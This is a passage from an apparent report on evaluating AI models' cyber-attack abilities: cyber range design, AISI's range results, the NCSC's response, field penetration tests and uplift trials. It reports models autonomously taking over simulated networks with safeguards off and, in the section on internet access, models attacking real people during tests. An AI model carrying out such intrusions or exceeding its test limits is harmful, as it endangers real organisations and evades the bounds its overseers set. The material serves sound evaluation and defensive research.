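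There were reasons to expect too few false alarms in the simulation. Real networks carry a lot of harmless anomalies, such as malformed data and sudden floods of traffic from faulty software, and some of these look exactly like attacks. McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had considered including them. The simulated base also had suspiciously little traffic. It supposedly had hundreds of workstations, but on four days that he checked, its traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, as McHugh expected, a system that raised 10 a day at 50 kilobits per second would raise 100 a day at 500.

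The mix of attacks was unrealistic too. Only 64 of the 311 attacks were probes, in which an attacker examines a system without breaking in, although probes were by far the most commonly reported kind in practice. An overall detection rate depends heavily on this mix. A system that catches 90% of probes and 40% of everything else would catch about 50% of the attacks in the laboratory's mix, but 85% on a network where nine in ten attacks are probes. The higher rate isn't necessarily better, because the system still misses most of the serious attacks.

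The layout made cheating easy, though McHugh accused nobody of it. The laboratory aimed nearly half the attacks in the test phase at one machine and, apart from probes, attacked few of the other simulated machines. A developer who noticed this during the training weeks could have set a system to watch only the machines that were attacked, which would have cut false alarms without improving detection.

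Despite the faults he listed, McHugh wrote that the artificial conditions might not have mattered, but that experimenters who use such conditions have to show that they did not affect the outcome, perhaps with a pilot study. He had relied on the public record, so the laboratory may have made checks that it never published. He also called the tests the only large-scale attempt of their kind. Still, readers could not tell how far the results were wrong, or in which direction. It might have helped a great deal if the laboratory had run a few detectors on real traffic inside a base, without releasing that traffic, and compared the number of false alarms with the number in the tests.

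If the detection software on a cyber range produces no false alarms, a defender can treat every alert as a sign of an intruder, which no real security team can do. Before testing a model, the evaluator should run the range for an ordinary working week with no attack and compare the number of alerts per machine with the number at real companies.

### Setting each feature

An evaluator can avoid the laboratory's problem by recording where each feature of the range came from. The evaluator first defines the target setting specifically enough to look for data about it, such as British companies with 50 to 250 employees, standard detection software and no security staff at night. "A company network" would be too vague. The evaluator then lists the features that could affect an attacker's success.

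*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about AISI's move from capture-the-flag tasks to ranges, has a good starting list of features. For each feature, the table adds possible data sources and a variation to test.

| Feature | Data on the target setting | A variation to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating systems | Companies' inventories of their machines | Replace some Linux servers with Windows machines |
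| Network layout | Network diagrams, firewall rules | Remove or add one barrier between departments |
| False leads | Reports from hired penetration testers | Double the number of machines that lead nowhere |
| Monitoring | Alert records and response times | Switch the response to alerts on or off |
| Starting access | Incident responders' records | Start from an ordinary employee's account or from outside |

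The operating systems are probably the easiest part to get right, since a company's inventory shows which ones it runs and how old the versions are. Most puzzles run on Linux servers, but Ghanem wants tests to include Windows and the specialised systems that control industrial equipment.

Layout takes more engineering. A typical puzzle consists of a few containers (lightweight packages of software) that can all reach one another. Real networks have internal barriers, so an intruder may have to find a route through several machines and turn back when a route fails. AISI considered adding barriers to its containers but chose to run full virtual machines on its own servers, because containers would still have been poor at handling other operating systems and realistic monitoring.

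False leads are harder to set, because companies don't keep records of how confusing their networks are. Penetration test reports could at least show how many of the machines the testers examined turned out to be useful. Designers of puzzles for people leave out dull searching. Ghanem thinks models and people probably differ most in the dull parts, so leaving them out discards useful information. Clues also need to make sense together, such as a document on one machine that describes the layout of another part of the network. In his view, programs that assemble ranges from a stock of vulnerabilities rarely produce clues that do.

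Ghanem said he would probably check first whether a model can avoid being caught. But when AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones 14 months later, it did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. A designer's stated principles are therefore poor evidence of what a particular range contains, and evaluators should publish the settings they used.

AISI's ranges assume that the attacker is already inside the network, because there are many ways to get in. Ghanem added that they did not test whether a model could exploit employees once inside. If a claim is about attacks that start outside the network, the evaluator also has to account for how often the model gets in. As a hypothetical example, a model that gets into 20% of companies and takes over 30% of the networks it enters would succeed at 6% of companies overall.

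Most features will vary across the target companies. If a third of the companies have no internal barriers, a single range with a typical number of barriers would misrepresent them. The evaluator would do better to build two versions of the range and either weight the results or report them separately. Where no data exists, the evaluator should make a guess, label it as a guess and test a different value later.

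The next step is a review by practitioners, ideally some who run networks of this kind and some who break into them professionally. One method is to give reviewers a day of logs from the range and a day from a consenting company, with names removed, and ask which is which and how they can tell. This is stricter than asking whether the range seems realistic, since reviewers may say yes out of politeness. If they can tell because the simulated staff never take a lunch break, the designer can decide whether that difference matters to an attacker.

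### Changing one feature at a time

The last step is to change one feature at a time, keep everything else the same and measure how the success rate changes. The results show which details are worth more money. If doubling the number of dead ends makes no difference, better data on dead ends is not a priority. With six features and two settings each, the evaluator needs seven versions of the range, one baseline and one for each change, whereas testing every combination would take 64.

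Testing one feature at a time can mislead evaluators when features interact. Suppose a model takes over a network with no defender or simulated employees in 60% of runs. Adding only a defender lowers the rate to 25%, and adding only simulated employees leaves it at 60%. With both, the rate might be 40%, because the defender has to find the attack among the employees' ordinary activity. An evaluator who added each feature separately might wrongly conclude that employees don't matter. Evaluators should therefore also test the two features together.

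Small effects take many more runs to detect than large ones. Ten runs of each version are usually enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 10%. An evaluator needs about 95 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%. At AISI's cap of 100 million tokens per attempt, those 190 runs could use 19 billion tokens to measure the effect of one feature.

*AgentCyberRange*, by researchers at Fudan University in China, shows how much one feature, the information given to the model, can affect results. Its tasks include 110 weaknesses in 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. At the hardest level, the model starts with only an address. Easier levels add information, such as a map of the network or the type of weakness to look for. GPT-5.5, now an old model but the best of the six systems tested, solved 16.1%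 of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks at first. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%.

Much of the difficulty lay in working out where to look, especially on the web tasks. Other obstacles mattered too, since the model failed more than half the tasks even with the hints. How much the range should hint depends on which attacker the claim is about. A criminal who buys a network map from a former employee starts with something close to a hint, while one who picks a company at random does not.

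Some of the networks contain decoys, antivirus software or an operator who reacts to suspicious activity. Models sometimes altered their attacks to get past the defences on a machine. Comparing the defended networks with the undefended ones would isolate the effect of the defences only if the networks were otherwise alike. Models also found flaws that the designers had not planted, including a previously unknown one in the image-generation program ComfyUI. A range built from real software may always contain such flaws, so its scoring should record what the attacker achieved, whichever route it took. Ghanem also favours scoring effects, such as whether the attacker got data out, over checking for a hidden string.

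### Adding defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* contains some of the most direct evidence on the effect of defenders. Its overall success rates with and without defenders are not directly comparable, because the undefended figures include commercial practice networks on which the researchers never placed a defender. Comparisons on the same network are more informative. On two networks built with an open platform called MHBench, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the most effective defence.

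The researchers arranged the defence on these networks in three ways: one AI agent at a point the attacker had to pass, a separate agent on every machine, or a single agent with full control of all the machines. The agents watched for intruders and also began closing weaknesses at the start of each one-hour run. The initial repairs took between 3 and 15 minutes.

Few real companies could repair a whole network in a quarter of an hour, partly because they have to check that the repairs don't stop anyone working. If no employees depend on a simulated network, a defender can shut down anything suspicious without disrupting work. Some of the fall from 100% to zero may therefore be due to repairs faster than the target companies could make. To find out how much, evaluators could run one version in which the defender may only make repairs before the attack and another in which it may only respond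 to alerts.

"Defended" is too vague a setting, as one failure shows. On the simulated company network, a small model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also removed malware that the larger model left in place. But it did not replace the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the system. The attacker gained control of 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. If the range had recorded only time to detection, the smaller model would have ranked as the better defender.

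All nine authors are affiliated with Alias Robotics, the security company behind the smaller model, or with CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated exercises and supplied the company and military scenarios. Both firms stand to gain if customers decide that ordinary ranges are out of date and that AI defenders work, which is a reason to want replication. Still, the paper is more credible because it reports the failure of Alias Robotics' own model. Outsiders can try to repeat the MHBench experiments, but they would need access to repeat the company and military ones, since those scenarios are not public.

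The paper argues that AI defenders also keep tests from becoming too easy, since attackers and defenders will improve together. This helps anyone who wants a lasting contest, but it makes the attacker's score harder to use in a deployment decision. If both sides improve equally, the score stays the same even though companies without an AI defender face a stronger attacker. An evaluator should therefore keep one version of the defender fixed over time and always run the range without a defender as well. The evaluator can add new defenders as separate conditions.

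### Repeatability, cost and safety

Live defenders make a range more realistic but less repeatable. Human defenders learn from the first attack, so the second attacker faces a different team, and AI defenders behave differently from run to run. A useful compromise is a scripted defender that, for example, cuts a machine off from the network 30 minutes after a serious alert. This is crude but identical for every model. The evaluator can base the delay on real response times, then also try delays of 5 minutes and 8 hours. A few runs against human defenders would show whether the script is far too weak or too strong.

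Suitable ranges are also scarce. Ghanem says this is because the people with the skills to build them are busy defending real networks, which he thinks is probably the right priority. Many existing ranges train people on one weakness at a time, so they leave an attacker few choices. Others date from the early 2020s and suit the much narrower AI systems of that time. Even a good range needs maintenance as companies replace their software. If money is short, a plain network with realistic monitoring will usually support a claim about defended companies better than a detailed network with no monitoring.

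Realism and safety conflicted most sharply over internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute allowed internet access deliberately. According to OpenAI, it let models find their own tools and work under conditions closer to those of a real attacker. After models used it against real people in a small number of runs, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It tightened its controls on internet access with help from the NCSC, and by 1 October 2026 it was able to resume most of its testing.

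Blocking internet access makes the range less realistic, because criminals can look things up. It probably lowers scores, which weakens any argument that a model is safe because it failed. It matters less for claims about what a model can do with a fixed set of tools. Evaluators can restore some realism by stocking the range with the manuals and common tools an attacker would download, but this doesn't test whether the model can find them.

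Evaluators could also let the model search a stored copy of part of the web. OpenAI has adopted one for training its most advanced models, as Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The model could search the copy without reaching anyone's live systems, and the copy would be identical in every run, unlike the live internet. Evaluators would have to remove published solutions and refresh the copy often enough to include recently disclosed flaws.

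Isolation can also fail by accident. OpenAI reports that a configuration error left internet access open while Irregular, a company that tests its models, ran puzzles that were supposed to be offline. Before each series of runs, evaluators should try to reach a machine they control outside the range from inside it, and start only if every attempt fails.

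## Interpreting results from AISI's cyber ranges

After AISI reported in December 2026 that two models had taken over its hardest range, the NCSC told British organisations to reassess their cyber risk. To judge whether that advice follows from the results, an evaluator needs to know how this range differs from AISI's earlier ones and which of the test's simplifications helped or hindered the models.

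### The three ranges

The Last Ones is a weakly defended company network with a planted route of 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it has about 20 machines on four subnetworks. Cooling Tower has both industrial control systems and ordinary office systems, and Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems in April.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has three separately managed groups of Windows machines, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive tasks. The machines run protective software and sign or encrypt the traffic between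 them. A model starts with no login, on a machine connected to the network, and has to gain administrative control of the research group.

AISI did not deliberately build a route through Zero Energy, so if every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models lacked skill or the network was secure. Two models succeeded, which showed that a route existed, so AISI could attribute a third model's failure to that model and its set-up.

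### The results in order

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs that reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
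| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps on The Last Ones, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to AISI. Mythos Preview's three successful runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its seven unsuccessful runs therefore averaged about 18, only a little above Opus 4.6's 16, so most of its lead came from the runs it finished.

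The newer version doubled the number of takeovers from three to six, but with ten runs each this is weak evidence of improvement. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 runs, one version or the other would get at least six of them 37% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely, but a run of failures followed by a few successes can also be luck. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. AISI took the results as a sign that later versions of the same model can change AISI's estimate of what the best models can do.

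On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models solved the range every time they finished, so their results differ only in time and cost.

Headlines tended to cite GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, compares that time with the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects to coverage that treats the two times as a race, because AISI was building a network while the model was breaking into it. Neither time shows how long a human attacker would need.

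The price per success is more useful than the price per run. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, a model that succeeded three times in ten would cost about $283 per takeover ($85 ÷ 0.3). GPT-6.2 Astra completed a harder task for less, mainly because none of its runs failed. These figures cover only model usage. A criminal would also need a way to use the model without safeguards, which could cost far more than $168.

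The results of 30% in April and 100% in December do not establish a trend, because the developers, the models and the ranges all changed in between. AISI says it cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. It has not yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy, so nobody knows whether Claude Mythos Preview would have solved it in April.

The comparison among OpenAI's three models is much firmer, because they faced the same range. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. This is unlikely to be chance. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the probability that all three failures among 15 runs would be Sol's, and none GPT-6.2 Astra's, is 1 in 455. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a sharp rise in ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, on different tests. Sol may still be capable of taking over such a network, since AISI notes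 that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

### What 12 successes out of 12 establish

A perfect score doesn't mean that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate on Zero Energy is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*¹². To find the lowest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set this chance at 5%:

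*p*¹² = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

A model with a success rate below 78% would have had less than a one in 20 chance of a perfect score, so 78% is a one-sided 95% lower bound. A one-sided bound suits someone who only wants to know how low the rate might be. A two-sided interval, like the 7% to 65% interval for three successes in ten, would start at about 74%.

The bound for GPT-6 Astra is 76%, based on 11 successes in 11 completed runs. An infrastructure fault cut its twelfth run short, and counting that run as a failure would lower the bound to about 66%. Excluding it is reasonable if the fault was unrelated to how the run was going. But longer runs are more likely to hit a fault, so such faults tend to remove slow runs, which may be the ones most likely to fail. The effect is small when only one run is lost.

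The bound of 78% applies only to this network with these settings. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from a large collection of similar networks, solving that one network would give a lower bound of only 5% on the share of the collection that the model can solve. Solving three different networks out of three would raise the bound to 37%, and the model would have to solve 12 out of 12 to reach 78%.

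AISI did not pick the network at random, so even the 5% is only an illustration. Any wider conclusion depends on how Zero Energy differs from real networks.

### Zero Energy's limits, one by one

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result overstates what an ordinary customer could do with the released product. According to Thesis9, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for riskier cyber requests and intended a more permissive version only for approved security users, whom it continues to monitor.

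Zero Energy's protective software worked automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to them, so the result overstates success against companies that respond quickly. How much it overstates success depends partly on when the attack happens. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run that began at 6 p.m. would end at about 9:24 the next morning, and the fastest run would end before midnight. Even GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours would fit between Friday evening and Sunday afternoon. A company with no night or weekend cover is therefore closer to the range than one with staff on duty around the clock. Protective software can sometimes stop an attack by itself, but it did not stop these, so the result is stronger evidence about protected networks than anything from The Last Ones, which had no such software.

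The third limit is that AISI turned off a Windows feature that keeps login secrets in an isolated part of memory, where an intruder who controls the rest of the machine has trouble reaching them. The feature worked badly on the layers of virtual machines that made up the range. Turning it off may make the result overstate success against companies that use the feature, but not against companies that have never switched it on.

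The range also ran old software. Its security updates dated from before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the machines lacked at least ten weeks of fixes. The results therefore overstate how well the model would do against a company that updates promptly, though plenty of companies are further behind than that. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because AISI says the Astra models did original security research and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Such research can find weaknesses that the software's makers don't yet know about, and updates would not fix those.

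The lack of cloud services and real users could make the results overstate or understate how well a model would do against a real company. Employees make mistakes that help intruders, and a real company's forgotten equipment offers extra ways in, but a bigger and messier network takes longer to search. The lack of cloud services is a more basic problem because the runs provide no evidence about attacks on them. According to Zorz, AISI calls a network with no cloud systems unusual today, since most organisations rely on cloud providers to manage logins.

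A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the machines on the network's outer edge. They still had no logins, but AISI says they effectively began with a foothold in the network. The results therefore overstate the models' success at an attack that starts from outside. The mistake matters little for claims about an intruder who is already inside, which is where AISI's earlier ranges started on purpose. It is also realistic, because unintended errors expose many real companies too, and this one occurred even though a specialist firm and two government bodies worked on the network's design. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

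No person steered the models once they had started, so the results understate what a skilled attacker could do with them. An attacker might rescue a stalled run or point out a quicker route. Better software around the model or a larger budget could also help. On Zero Energy, such help could not raise a success rate that was already 100%, though it could cut the time and cost. The understatement matters more for harder networks and for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had room to improve. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

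The results also have two smaller limits. The models had no internet access, so the results probably understate what they could do with it. The goal was also narrow, because a run ended when the model obtained the administrator's credential. A criminal who wants money has more work to do after that point, so the results overstate success at extortion. But some criminals could do serious damage without gaining that much control, and the results understate how often a model could help them succeed.

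Counting the limits on each side would not give a net answer, because one limit could outweigh all the others. For a company with a fast security team, the missing defenders probably matter most. For a small firm that outsources its IT and checks its alerts once a week, the range is closer to reality, and the cloud services may be the biggest difference. AISI could reduce the uncertainty with little work by checking the records of its 23 successful runs to see how many relied on the router error or the missing protection. Repairing each fault and running the models again would be better, because a model that finds one route closed may find another.

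AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". They are a floor for what the models can do in this environment, since the models did it and might do more with extra help. They are not a floor for the success rate against real companies, which could be well below the score on the range. The same caution applies to AISI's view that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of OpenAI's scale. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The models plainly worked from a high-level goal, but the network had nobody monitoring it and a standard protection switched off. Whether such a network counts as hardened depends on OpenAI's definition, so more runs would not settle the question.

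### What the NCSC concluded

The NCSC published its response on the same day as AISI's results, writing that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Its specific conclusions, quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, are more measured, and the evidence behind them varies.

The NCSC warned readers not to take the result as proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The test used one network, which had no defenders and accidentally gave the attacker a head start, so the result cannot prove that claim.

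It then said that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a scheme of basic protections, or of the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. The reasoning is that a model able to take over a well-designed network should manage a badly designed one. This assumes that what makes a network weak by human standards also makes it easy for a model, and that a company with poor basic security will not respond to an attack much faster than Zero Energy did. Both assumptions are plausible, and the results on The Last Ones support the first, because earlier and weaker models took over a poorly protected network.

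The evidence supports this conclusion, partly because the conclusion is modest. "A proportion" could mean 1% of networks or 60%. A minister deciding how much to spend on a response would want to know which, and results from AISI's ranges cannot determine that. The conclusion also describes what the models could do, not how many attackers will have access to them without safeguards.

The NCSC added that such attacks would probably be detectable. Zero Energy offers little support for this, because nobody was there to detect the attacks, and AISI says that the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection on a live network. The NCSC may well be right, since it knows about real intrusions, and activity that continues for 15 hours gives defenders many chances to notice it. AISI could check by mixing the logs with a normal week's activity, giving them to a security team that doesn't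 know which machines the model attacked, and recording how soon the team notices the attack. Until someone does this, a company should not treat likely detection as one of its defences.

The NCSC's forecast that open-weight models will reach comparable cyber ability during 2027 has better support. Anyone can download and modify these models, so their developers cannot enforce safeguards or withdraw them. In July, AISI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Counting from November 2026, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, open models would catch up to that level between March and June 2027. The NCSC's forecast runs to December, which allows for a lag of up to 13 months, nearly twice the top of AISI's estimate.

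But that lag comes from comparisons with models released before the jumps of April 2026, and AISI cautioned that the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. AISI also gave less weight to the comparison on its ranges because it had so few. On The Last Ones, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular skill or could not sustain a long plan. If the problem is sustaining long plans, open models could take longer to solve Zero Energy than the average lag suggests.

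The NCSC's best supported conclusion is that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date. Before April 2026 no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones, so a company could reasonably have assumed in 2025 that no AI system would carry out a whole attack alone. AI systems have now done so on three ranges. A review may still find that a company's risk has barely changed, perhaps because its valuable systems are not connected to anything. But a review costs little, so this evidence is enough to justify one.

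The NCSC advised taking systems off the internet where possible and updating the rest within hours instead of days. It had already warned of more attacks before AISI published these results. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on the NCSC's annual report in November, when experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The Zero Energy results make the advice more urgent but do not test it. AISI ran the models against one set of old updates and did not report a comparison with current ones, so these runs cannot show how many of the 23 takeovers faster updating would have prevented. Running the range again with every update installed would show whether the advice works against these models and help a company decide how much disruption from hurried updates to accept.

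## Comparing range scores with performance on real systems

The 23 takeovers of Zero Energy in AISI's tests all happened on one simulated network. More runs there would not show how often the same models would take over a real company's network, so that evidence has to come from outside the simulation. Researchers have tested AI agents on live networks with the owners' permission, measured how much people achieve with a model's help, and counted the software flaws that models help to find. In 2026, several models also broke into real organisations during tests, which their evaluators had not intended.

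### Field tests with the owner's permission

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Everyone started with an ordinary student's account. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses. One of the agents was a new system called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model hands leads to other models working in parallel and a separate module checks what they find.

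Findings earned points for technical difficulty and severity. The better of two versions of ARTEMIS, which combined models from several developers, scored 95.2 and came second to a professional who scored 111.4. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. The scoring favoured difficult exploits over the easy ones that professional testers usually go for, but ARTEMIS would still rank second on severity alone and third on the number of valid findings.

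The other version of ARTEMIS used only GPT-5 and finished in the middle of the ranking. This version is more useful for judging benchmarks because Lin and colleagues also ran it on the puzzle benchmark Cybench, which let them compare it with CyAgent, a simpler agent, on both tests.

| Agent and model | Cybench puzzles solved | Score on the university network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
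| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

With the same model, the two agents differ on Cybench by about one puzzle in 40, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent on the university network. CyAgent declared itself finished in under two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for the full ten by summarising its progress and starting new sessions. That ability matters little on a short puzzle. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5 only with CyAgent would have got its puzzle score about right but badly underestimated what it could do on a real network. CyAgent scored four points higher on the network with Claude Sonnet 4 than with GPT-5, even though Sonnet 4 is weaker on Cybench, but a gap that small between single runs could easily be chance. The only benchmark in this comparison consists of puzzles, and a long cyber range would probably have separated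 the two agents better.

Some differences between people and agents came from the interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a machine controlled through a graphical web page, a kind of interface ARTEMIS handled badly. But when modern browsers would not load an older server's page, the professionals gave up, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. A range would need both graphical interfaces and outdated software to capture these differences.

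Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint, so it seems to have had more trouble noticing such flaws than exploiting them. A moderately skilled attacker could supply similar hints.

The study cannot give a success rate against defended networks, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. A list of those approvals would let readers rescore each participant as if the first flagged action had ended the attempt. That would be a harsh estimate, since participants might have been quieter if anyone had been trying to stop them. The study also measured how well participants found and exploited weaknesses, not whether they could take over the whole network, and it covered one university with too few participants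 for statistical tests. The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about what an American penetration tester earns, while the version that cost $18 an hour ranked in the middle.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week field test in which AISI staff used several models to attack a copy of the institute's research platform, which runs on a commercial cloud service. The copy held no real data, but its defences and detection systems matched those of the live platform. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step route for less than £150, through a misconfiguration that AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed.

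This exercise fills part of the gap left by Zero Energy, which had no cloud services. It also provides some evidence about detection. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeatedly trying to take on other identities. Whether those alerts would have protected the data depends on when they came and how quickly someone acted. An evaluator repeating the exercise should record when the first alert came and when the model first reached forbidden data.

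The test also shows why the number of flaws a model reports is a poor measure. When the models only read the source code, they produced the most "high" and "critical" warnings, but many described problems that were minor or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort them, so this method took the most staff time even though it was the easiest to start. The attacks on the running system produced fewer doubtful results because it was clear whether a model had reached the data.

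The two field tests show that agents can find and exploit real mistakes that nobody planted. Neither test supports a percentage for companies in general, because each covers one network, and owners who agree to such tests may be unusually confident in their security or unusually concerned about it.

### People and agents on the same tasks

The research organisation RAND has measured how people and AI agents perform on the same challenges. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, commissioned by AISI, in which a randomly chosen half of 157 participants had access to AI models from 2025. The participants, some novices and some with technical skills, attempted three attack chains. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate with AI was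 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

Models can make a difference even when a trial's result is not significant. In an invented example, 20% of 40 novices without AI complete the chain, compared with 38% of 40 novices with it. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −1.5 to +37.5 percentage points, so the trial could rule out neither zero uplift nor a near tripling of the completion rate. Trials on the harder chains are even less informative, because a modest improvement is hard to detect when almost everybody fails.

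When RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in all, whereas people had been given eight hours. This result is more informative than a score alone because the earlier human results show that the tasks were hard for people with some cybersecurity background. But the models in the later test were newer, and they also acted as agents instead of answering questions in a chat. Running the 2025 models as agents, or giving people the newer ones as chatbots, would show how much each change mattered.

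RAND infers that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible because the prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, but RAND's staff wrote them and restarted processes that hung. A small trial with novices would test the claim directly. The researchers also saw one model use progress that another had left on the target, so evaluators who want independent runs should restore the target before each one.

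Trials with people measure several things that an autonomous run misses. The control group shows what attackers would have achieved without AI. If a model completes an attack in 60% of runs but the people who might use it succeed 55% of the time without it, the model adds little for them. Trials also show at which stage of an attack AI helps. Aguirre and colleagues found the strongest uplift for novices on the first questions of each chain, and think that AI gave them enough basic skill or motivation to continue. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. A test with safeguards switched off cannot measure this delay.

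Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents in a hacking contest with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams with AI were considerably more productive, while less skilled teams gained less. This is roughly the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial, possibly because the contest used agents and the trial used chatbots. But the most capable experienced teams may have been the first to adopt AI, in which case they would have done well without it.

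Even a randomised trial can miss real uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people in the control group may secretly use a model, which would make uplift look smaller than it is. It also recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. This reduces false discoveries, but in a safety test it makes a real danger more likely to be judged unproven. A developer who wants to argue that a model gives little uplift should report the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift and explain why an effect of that size would be acceptable.

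Trials in biology suggest that AI's benefits on computer tasks may not carry over to practical work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an earlier trial in which AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. But in a laboratory trial with 153 novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found that 5.2% of those with AI completed the whole procedure, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. These percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial had little power to detect an effect on completion. The gap between test tasks and real work should be smaller in hacking, where both are done on a computer and neither requires manual skill.

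### Records of newly found flaws

If models have become much better at finding software flaws, public records of newly discovered flaws should show it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined these records and Claude Mythos Preview's benchmark scores.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw rather than find one. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Even a three-month lead would be a clear jump. However, the index includes AISI's puzzles and ranges, so its agreement with AISI's results does not independently confirm them.

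At 21 large organisations that took part in Project Glasswing or similar work, the number of serious new flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations were probably searching much harder than before. Epoch AI could not separate the effect of the extra searching from the effect of more capable models.

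A rise of 262% means 3.62 times as many flaws. If the organisations had also spent 3.62 times as much on searching, the number found per dollar would be unchanged. If they had spent three times as much, it would have risen by about 21%. Even with the spending figures, the calculation would be rough. Searching the same code again usually finds fewer and fewer new flaws, which would make the model look worse than it is. The first thorough search also finds flaws that have accumulated for years, which would make the model look better than it is.

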